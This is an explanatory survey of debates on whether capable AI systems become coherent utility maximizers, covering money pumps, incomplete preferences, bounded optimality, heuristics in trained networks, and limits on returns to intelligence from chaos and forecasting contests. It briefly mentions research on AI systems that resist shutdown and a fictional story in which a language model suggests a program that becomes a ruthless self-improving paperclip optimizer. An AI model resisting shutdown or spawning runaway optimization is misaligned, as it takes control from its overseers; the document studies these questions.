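Thornley's solution to money pumps that exploit a gap is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Suppose you can take the egg with a dollar now, or move on and choose between the album and the egg alone. You don't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, so you might move on. You don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so without the rule you might then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off. Under the rule, you must take the album once you have passed up the egg with a dollar, and this doesn't go against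 any of your preferences.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Critics reply that real agents seldom know what offers lie ahead. Thornley answers that an agent that loses money because it didn't know about a later offer has a problem with its knowledge, not its preferences. The critics also argue that an agent with complete preferences needs no record of the offers it has refused, so that design might be simpler to train.

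The dispute has continued because preferential gaps may be useful for safety. Thornley has proposed using them to build an AI system that doesn't resist shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such gaps would make the system follow dominated strategies, but Petersen presents theorems to the contrary in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

Thornley's objection undermines less of Yudkowsky's conclusion than the title of Thornley's essay suggests. An agent that follows the rule makes no losing series of trades, so people still won't catch it wasting money. But they can no longer assume that it has a utility function, and it may look inconsistent when it isn't. For example, it could choose the egg over the album one day and, in an unrelated choice on another day, choose the album over the egg plus a dollar. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean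 Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that, in the data used to train AI systems, a fully rational chooser can look less than rational if it has to choose between things it can't compare.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) is more sympathetic to the money-pump arguments than Thornley is. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behavior, but he finds no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or less, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

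His more important objection concerns the pressure against waste. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Companies keep this system, so either circular preferences do them little harm or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

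Bales thinks the same may hold for AI systems. To exploit a system's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and control the relevant goods. Such a person could often cheat the system in other ways that coherent preferences would not prevent, such as feeding it false information. Losses can also happen without an exploiter, as the taxi rides show, but Bales argues that this gives an agent reason to remove only the kinds of incoherence that ordinary events are likely to expose.

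Removing incoherence also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets, and checking for coherence takes computation. A stranger problem arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must drop one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse. An incoherent agent therefore doesn't always have a clear reason to repair itself, although Yudkowsky counts self-repair among the pressures toward coherence.

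*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) follows Bales in concluding that maximizing expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources. Bales still expects optimization to push AI systems toward behavior that is harder to exploit, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Because AI systems will operate among humans, they may become harder to exploit in the ways humans are capable of. Yudkowsky argued for something similar, but he expects people to find no large violation that they can predict, while Bales describes only a tendency.

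### A pressure of unknown strength

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends such a tendency against Shah. She accepts that any behavior could be coherent for some possible agent, but an actual agent has particular preferences inside it, and those can conflict. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, so they go nowhere. Both cars are parked for now, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an AI system whose preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an outsider could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done.

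Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans wastes effort because each one undoes the last one's work. It will get further if it settles on one plan, whichever it is. Shah's construction shows that a reformed agent could end up wanting an exact series of twitches, but Grace thinks this is unlikely for an agent that starts with ordinary preferences about things like money.

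AI Impacts, in an article written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold for the pressure toward coherence to make an agent repair itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. The agent's creators could also make the repair if they met similar conditions. AI Impacts adds that, as far as anyone knows, the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

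The evidence on the strength of this effect is mixed. Humans still make the usual choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though a developer can correct an AI system much faster than evolution can change a species. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer circular preferences in more capable language models, which fits Grace's prediction but doesn't show whether the remaining cycles will disappear.

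## The view that capable systems keep their heuristics

Checking preferences for cycles takes computation, and so does avoiding any other kind of error. On a machine with limited speed and memory, preventing some errors would use computation that is more useful elsewhere, so a well-designed system will keep many of its heuristics. People who hold this view expect superhuman systems to still rely on heuristics, but better ones than humans use.

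### Bounded optimality

The formal basis for this view is bounded optimality, which ranks programs instead of actions. Russell and Subramanian start from an agent function f, which assigns an action to every series of observations the agent might receive. They write V(f, E) for the average utility of following f in a set of environments E, with each environment weighted by its probability. A perfectly rational agent follows the best function of all:

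f_opt = the f with the highest V(f, E)

This definition doesn't mention a machine, and there may be no program that produces the actions of f_opt in time. Russell and Subramanian therefore separate feasible functions from computable ones. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible for a machine M only if a program on M gives the output when the agent needs it. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program l among those that M can run:

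l_opt = the l with the highest V(l, M, E)

A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so it could run any of roughly 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them must have the best average result against human grandmasters under tournament rules, though the definition gives no method for finding it.

Because V is an average, the best program may play badly in some positions if playing well there would use time or memory that is more useful in others. The best program also depends on E, so a program that is bounded-optimal against grandmasters may not be bounded-optimal against other computers.

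### When a rule beats an exact method

Suppose a simple rule gives an answer worth 90 after 1 second, an exact method gives an answer worth 100 after 20 seconds, and each second of delay costs 1. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed cost of delay, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time:

Rule: 90 − 1 = 89

Exact method: 100 − 20 = 80

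The rule is the better choice on this machine. On a machine ten times faster, the rule is worth 90 − 0.1 = 89.9 and the exact method is worth 100 − 2 = 98, so a system that kept the rule would not be making full use of its hardware. Some heuristics will disappear for this reason as computers improve.

But faster machines also take on larger problems. Suppose the task is to plan a delivery route, and the exact method's running time doubles with each added stop, while the rule stays as fast and as good as before. On the faster machine, the values are:

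| Added stops | Time for the exact method | Value of the exact method | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 seconds | 98 | 89.9 |
| 1 | 4 seconds | 96 | 89.9 |
| 2 | 8 seconds | 92 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 16 seconds | 84 | 89.9 |

With three more stops, the rule does better again. Another tenfold increase in speed would let the exact method do better with up to five added stops, and even a millionfold increase adds only about 20 stops. Which real problems grow this way is a question for complexity theory, and someone may still discover a faster exact method.

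Often an agent doesn't know how much time it has. Suppose an interruption is equally likely at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has so far. A quick rule worth 50 takes 1 second and a slower one worth 80 takes 5 seconds. The possible programs are worth:

Slow rule alone: 0.5 × 80 = 40

Quick rule alone: 0.9 × 50 = 45

Quick rule, then slow rule: 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 57

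The best program can use two rules even when one is much better than the other. Russell and Subramanian applied this idea to a model of a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules outperformed the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware.

### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those the brain can carry out, with the highest value of

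expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

Thinking about a decision uses time and attention that a person may need for other things. Working out the best way to make each decision would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people don't have to do this each time, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of the problem and left them with simple rules that work well enough.

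One such rule, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", is to take the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 might look at the second of seven gambles and find that all its prizes are between $5.50 and $9.75. They can take it without looking at the other five. One of those might be better, but finding out would take time.

Some well-known human errors may have a similar origin. People often consider only the best and worst outcomes of a choice. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it can make them too afraid of flying or too keen on lotteries. If this explanation is right, the best heuristic for a limited mind can still err in a predictable direction. An observer with a week to study one decision may notice an error that the agent, who had thousands of other decisions to make, was right not to spend time avoiding.

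Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how close people come to this standard. In one line of experiments, people judging which way a group of dots was moving gathered more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required. The method also lets researchers revise their assumptions about the mind's limits when a prediction fails, so a good fit may partly reflect those revisions.

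### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones even when computation is unlimited. This differs from the heuristics discussed so far, which save effort but lose some accuracy.

Their main example is a rule called "take-the-best". To guess which of two cities has more people, you go through cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league, starting with the most reliable. You stop at the first cue that distinguishes the cities and ignore the rest. Another rule, "tallying", counts the cues in favor of each city and gives them all the same weight.

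Researchers compared both rules with multiple regression, a statistical method that calculates a separate weight for each cue, on 20 datasets. The tasks included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known data better than tallying did, but both simple rules predicted new cases more accurately than regression did. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7. Decision theorists who guessed the result beforehand typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

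To explain this, Gigerenzer and Brighton split prediction error into squared bias and variance, as in the building-cost example, plus noise that no method can remove. Here, variance is how much a method's predictions change from one sample to another. A flexible method can match many patterns, which reduces its bias, but it also fits chance features of the sample, which increases its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. The more bends they allowed, the better the curves fitted the sample, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best.

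The amount of data available determines whether a simple rule or a flexible method is more accurate. Suppose that, leaving noise aside, a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 10/n, where n is the number of observations, and a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 100/n. With 10 observations, the simple rule's error is 4 + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 10. With 100 observations, the errors are 4.1 and 1. A superhuman system with far more data than people have will therefore benefit less from simple rules, except for rare events such as wars, which provide few cases to learn from.

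The result also compares simple rules with particular rivals, not with an optimal agent. Extra information can't lower the expected performance of an agent that starts with the right probabilities and has unlimited computation, because the agent can ignore unhelpful cues. Simple rules don't beat every practical rival either. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a version that accounts for how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment, much as bounded optimality is relative to E.

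### Narrow rules inside trained networks

Nobody writes the internal rules of a neural network, so researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they use heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solved problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of individual neurons with activity from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do the arithmetic.

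The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others respond when a number is even or lies in a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they usually do. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit its pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because it is neither the method taught in school nor a memorized table of answers.

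The heuristics are narrow, but models can apply them to problems in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use a shared set of neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model could have worked it out in the other format.

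Such rules can produce predictable errors. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit, but the models seemed to combine two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. They made most of their errors when the cues pointed in opposite directions and nearly canceled out. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in how strongly one model preferred an answer, while the two cues explained 76%.

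These studies show that networks use heuristics, but not that heuristics are the best design for the task. A computer can subtract exactly with almost no work, so a system that can run code does not need a bag of rules to do it. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters.

A network can also perform very well without learning the general law behind its task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it had not seen before. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one dataset to another. Predicting orbits doesn't require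 Newton's law, since Johannes Kepler did it without one, but what the network had learned instead did not work for predicting forces.

The limits of the machine don't always explain why a network has a flawed rule. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many small networks to sort lists of 16 numbers. All of them reached perfect accuracy, but each learned one of two methods, depending on its random starting settings. Only one method also worked on much longer lists, and the other failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in a random order.

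At each step, the flawed method gives significant weight to between three and four candidates for the next number, while the better method does so for one or two. This causes little trouble in short random lists, where the numbers are usually far apart, but more in longer lists, where they are closer together. Both kinds of network have the same design and size, so the flawed networks could have used the better method. Training did not favor it, because both methods scored perfectly on nearly every training list. More varied training might remove a flaw like this without extra computing power.

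### The case against "strong coherence"

If a network's skills can consist of many narrow rules, its goals might too. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) argues that powerful AI systems are unlikely to have "strong coherence", meaning that one fixed utility function over states of the world explains all their decisions. DragonGod points out that humans and other animals lack strong coherence. Evolution favored friendship and play because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake, and how much they value them depends on the situation.

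This account draws on "shard theory", developed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Training strengthens whichever influences led to reward. The resulting system would repeat the kinds of thinking that worked well in the past instead of calculating which action best serves a fixed goal. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation. The argument doesn't go as far as the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent systems become less coherent.

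Evidence from animals is of limited use, because developers can change an AI system's design much more freely than evolution can change a brain. DragonGod also accepts that avoiding dominated strategies affects how agents act on their values. One commenter expects agents to resolve conflicts between the values they care about most, but not to turn themselves into maximizers of a single utility function, because that would go against some of their existing preferences.

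Another commenter objects that such an agent could still build a separate system that maximizes one function. DragonGod replies that people know how to produce sophisticated intelligent systems only through training and similar searches, which don't produce maximizers. The commenter answers that you can put any mind inside a loop that evaluates plans for a fixed goal, although this would be inefficient. Such a loop might behave much more coherently than the mind inside it. But it can choose only among the plans the mind thinks of, and it depends on the mind's estimates of their value, so it would still rely on the mind's heuristics.

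Relying on heuristics also does not make a system weak. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a language model that consists of "a pile of specific hacks" and has no goals of its own. When a user asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, the model suggests a short program that repeatedly asks it for ideas and carries them out. In this fictional story, running the program could lead to a system that improves itself and pursues paperclips ruthlessly, though the essay notes that the program might just crash. The story illustrates how a collection of narrow rules could produce strongly optimized behavior when a program uses it repeatedly.

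### Whether people could see the remaining errors

Someone who accepts all of this can still expect superhuman systems to look flawless to us. Efficiency relative to humans requires only that people can't predict or correct the system's errors, and a heuristic may go wrong only where people would too. Suppose human planners, working to the same deadlines as the delivery system, could produce routes worth at most 85. The system's rule, worth 89.9, falls about 10 short of a perfect route, but the planners can't improve on it. Similarly, a modern chess program relies on rough estimates of how good a position is, but an ordinary player can't improve on its moves.

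The two views conflict only when a heuristic makes errors that people can recognize. Yudkowsky's argument about incoherence suggests that such errors should be easy to remove, but the system or its developers must find them first. If the numbers in the sorting task range from 1 to 512, a random list of 16 has about a 6 in 10^28 chance of consisting of consecutive numbers. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, but a person who understood how the network sorts could find it with one well-chosen list.

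Even when the developers know about an error, correcting it may lower the program's average score. Suppose an error loses 10 points but happens only once in a million decisions. Preventing it would gain an average of 0.00001 points per decision. If checking for it takes a ten-thousandth of a second per decision and each second of delay loses 1 point, the check loses 0.0001 points per decision, ten times what it gains. The bounded-optimal program therefore leaves out the check and keeps an error that people can predict.

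This calculation changes if an opponent knows about the error and can exploit it by creating the rare situation on purpose. If the situation then happens once in a thousand decisions, the check gains a hundred times as much as it loses, and the program without it is no longer bounded-optimal.

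## The view that little is left to gain above human performance

Under both the coherence and heuristics arguments, a superhuman system could still make plenty of errors, but the arguments differ on whether people would notice them. A third view is that in much of what people care about, few errors are left to remove, because the best humans already do nearly as well as the evidence allows. On this view, the returns to intelligence (how much results improve as cognitive ability increases) are low above the human level.

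If the best humans are already nearly optimal at some task, a system that outperforms them must be nearly optimal too. An argument that treats the system as an optimal agent would then be almost correct, but the system's lead over those humans would be too small to give it much of an advantage.

### Chollet's bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion that intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound", rather than something like height that can grow without limit. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which changes little once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks that smart people have not quite reached the bound as individuals.

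The conversion he has in mind is probably the one that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used to define intelligence: how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. A bent coin shows why such a ratio has a maximum. Suppose you want to estimate how often the coin lands heads, you have 100 tosses to learn from, and the true rate is near 50%. If you use every toss, your typical error is

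√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

A learner that wastes half the tosses has a typical error of about 7.1 points, and one that wastes a tenth has a typical error of about 5.3. Using all the tosses instead of half cuts the error by 29%, but using all instead of nine tenths cuts it by only 5%. A learner that already makes full use of every toss can't improve without more tosses or other information about the coin.

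The comparison with a ball doesn't show how close humans already are to the maximum. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had suggested a year earlier that humans may be near it in a few specialized abilities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and making judgments from them. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if he talked about where to have lunch. Smith thinks AI will surpass Tao at mathematics but may never give much better lunch advice than a thoughtful human. However, a system with data on what thousands of people with your tastes had enjoyed might well give better advice than any friend, because it would have more evidence.

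Chollet's bound does not by itself imply a low ceiling on performance, because performance also depends on how much data a learner has seen. Two learners may be equally good at converting coin tosses into knowledge, but the typical error is 0.05 percentage points for one that has seen a million tosses and 5 percentage points for one that has seen a hundred. Chollet accepts that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but replies that humans can mostly get these advantages from external tools, such as computers.

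Smith doubts that tools and teamwork are enough. People who work together have to put what they know into words simple enough for others to follow, while a single AI system can use a vast, diffuse pattern without simplifying it. He suspects parts of nature follow regularities too complex for anyone to grasp or explain, as human language seems to, and that AI systems could exploit them anyway. If so, teams of people with computers are further from the optimum than Chollet thinks, even if each person learns from a few examples almost as well as possible. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but considers the post "mostly wrong".

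### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a testable version of the claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI can far surpass humans, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, to be high and human performance to be close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams aided by simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

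Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. If a forecaster says q, the expected squared error is

0.7 × 0.3 + (q − 0.7)²

The first term, 0.21, is irreducible, so even an optimal agent with the same evidence would have it. A human who says 65% adds only 0.0025, so the optimal agent's total would be about 1% lower. A human who says 40% adds 0.09, so the optimal agent's total would be 30% lower. The irreducible part is large in both cases, so the difficulty of predicting elections doesn't show that people predict them about as well as possible.

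The irreducible part also depends on the evidence. Someone with a better poll might justify a probability of 95%, which lowers the first term to 0.0475. If a system can find or collect more evidence than people can, it can raise the limit on its own performance.

Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks that collecting evidence is the real limit. In his view, we know few facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. He says better reasoning helps a lot in mathematics, coding and most administrative work, because good solutions there are fairly easy to find and check. But he thinks most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a smarter reasoner still needs new facts.

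### Errors that double

Chaos theory gives the most precise reason to expect low limits on performance. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a system with unlimited computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. They point out that there can be little room above human performance either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

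The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything. Heninger and Johnson reply that no one can measure positions exactly, and that in a chaotic system an approximate measurement doesn't give an approximately correct forecast for long. If errors double in every interval of length T, then

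error at time t = initial error × 2^(t/T)

A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest acceptable size, so

length of useful forecast = T × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches a fixed limit, 32 times the initial error with current measurements. Since 32 is 2⁵, the forecast lasts five doublings, or ten days. If measurements become a thousand times better, the forecast gains about ten more doublings and lasts about 30 days. If they become a million times better, it lasts about 50 days.

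Actual weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages for the same place after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson. Better measurement probably helps even less than in this example, because errors in small features such as single storm clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. Some initial error is also impossible to remove, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can quickly enlarge it to a visible size.

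But forecasters also lose accuracy by using an imperfect model of the weather, and better reasoning can reduce this loss without better instruments. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that up to early September 2026, the model predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days.

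The earlier forecasts had therefore not reached the limit of accuracy, even in the textbook example of a chaotic system. But the gain over earlier models is only one day. If errors double every two days, dividing every error by 1.4 would also gain one day. An extra day can matter a great deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate, so a small gain in accuracy may still be very valuable.

The argument from chaos has limits. The solar system is chaotic, but prediction errors take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can still predict next year's eclipses. Even where single events are unpredictable, their statistics may be predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next spring, but the usual number of rainy days is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, but that a superintelligence might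 find patterns in chaos that people have missed.

An agent that can act repeatedly also needs less foresight than one that has to make a single forecast. A pilot can't predict the turbulence a minute ahead but can keep the plane level by making corrections every second. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead a superhuman system can plan in detail more than it limits what the system can achieve with frequent corrections.

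### Limits that would bind any agent

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five limits on the returns to intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals take time to grow, so some experiments are slow however clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have to wait for larger accelerators. Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow change. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

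All five would also limit an optimal agent. If a superhuman system takes years to develop a drug because the trials take years, its slow progress doesn't show that it chose its experiments badly, or that human researchers would have chosen them equally well.

A common argument from the economy has the same problem. Smith observes that AI systems have become extremely capable, while daily life has hardly changed and productivity growth has been good but unremarkable. This could mean that extra intelligence is of little use, but the writer Ruxandra Teslo attributes the lack of change to governance and other obstacles, which would delay the benefits of even a perfect planner.

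Amodei still expects large gains. He thinks AI will overcome most of these limits over time, for instance by designing faster experiments, and could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Smith adds that people can run many copies of an AI system at once by building more data centers, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Together, these copies could accomplish much more than humans do, even if none reasoned better than a smart person.

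### What hominid evolution shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) contains the best-known argument that returns to cognitive ability don't fall steeply. It uses the evolution of the human brain as evidence of how useful extra ability was.

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If returns to improving the brain fell steeply, this larger size, with some improvements in organization, should have given our ancestors only a slight advantage. Humans instead developed language, agriculture and spacecraft. Brain tissue also needs a lot of energy, so natural selection should have stopped favoring larger brains once the added ability no longer made up for the extra energy. But hominid brains kept growing for about two million years. Yudkowsky concludes that further gains in ability did not require ever larger improvements to the brain.

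This is good evidence about returns below the human level, but much weaker evidence about returns above it. Chollet's ball might have been rough in chimpanzees and become nearly round in humans, but that would be a coincidence. Evolution stops enlarging a brain when the extra food it needs and the added danger at birth outweigh the benefits for reproduction, and there is no obvious reason this would happen just as the brain reaches the limit of what anyone can learn from the evidence. Heninger and Johnson, who argue that some tasks have low ceilings, also find it a bit suspicious to assume that humans are near the maximum in general.

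Another objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture. Human brains have changed little in the last 10,000 years, while human abilities have grown enormously through writing, tools and institutions. Chollet appealed to the importance of civilization in an earlier essay arguing against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Brains and culture clearly both matter, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to read, and a person raised without any culture wouldn't invent writing. The evolutionary record doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each, so it can't be used to estimate reliably how much a better brain alone would add.

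### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test the view more directly, because Narayanan and Kapoor named forecasting as a task with little room above trained humans. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that political experts predicted events barely better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock later identified the people now known as superforecasters, who did much better. The experts of 2005 were therefore well below the limit of what is possible.

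Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special preparation score a little over 61.

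All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100, but an optimal agent wouldn't score 100 either. Harford explains that you would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happens and 31.1% to everything that doesn't. His figures fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

where the Brier score is the average squared error. If the evidence supports a probability of either 90% or 10% on every question, an optimal agent has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and scores 70, and superforecasters are almost at the ceiling. If the evidence supports 98% or 2%, an optimal agent scores 86, and there is a lot of room above them. The scores alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

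The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, the first time any model had done so. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

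The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval tournaments, where people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots each combine their members' forecasts, and Metaculus chooses the bots by their performance on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

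100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all six comparisons:

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
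| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 would result, for example, if the professionals gave a 50% chance to an event that happened and the bots gave it 41%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%. The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). However, four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

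Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In an earlier 2026 Cup, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system won for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with Preseen and thinks AI systems are now close to the best humans.

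So far these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their essay, predicts that their claims about forecasting and persuasion will turn out to be false. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows the trained humans to work in teams and use software, and a team of ten professionals still performs as well as the best bots.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing point

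The two teams could be level because neither can get much better, or because the bots are on their way past the professionals. The bots' rate of progress doesn't yet show which. They gained almost 19 points in the nine months or so before spring 2026, but 1 point in the following four months, when the earlier pace would have given them about 8. It is unclear whether they slowed down, because the reported uncertainty implies a margin of error of about 7 points on the 1-point gain, and the earlier pace is uncertain too.

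Two optimal forecasters with the same evidence and prior beliefs would give the same probability for every event, so their scores against each other would always be zero. In spring 2026, the average score between the professional and bot teams over 99 questions had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points on single questions. A difference of that size arises when one team gives 50% to what happens and the other gives it about 42%. At least one team must often have been some distance from the best forecast, unless the difference came from evidence that only one team had. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half, and numeric questions may account for some of the variation.

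This disagreement proves there is room for improvement, but perhaps not much. Averaging forecasts of 50% and 42% gives a squared error that is 0.04² = 0.0016 lower than the average squared error of the two. That reduction is under 2% of a typical Brier score of 0.1. Alur and colleagues combined AI forecasts with market prices and improved more, by about 4.5% over the market alone. Neither figure is an upper limit, because averaging can't remove errors that both forecasters make.

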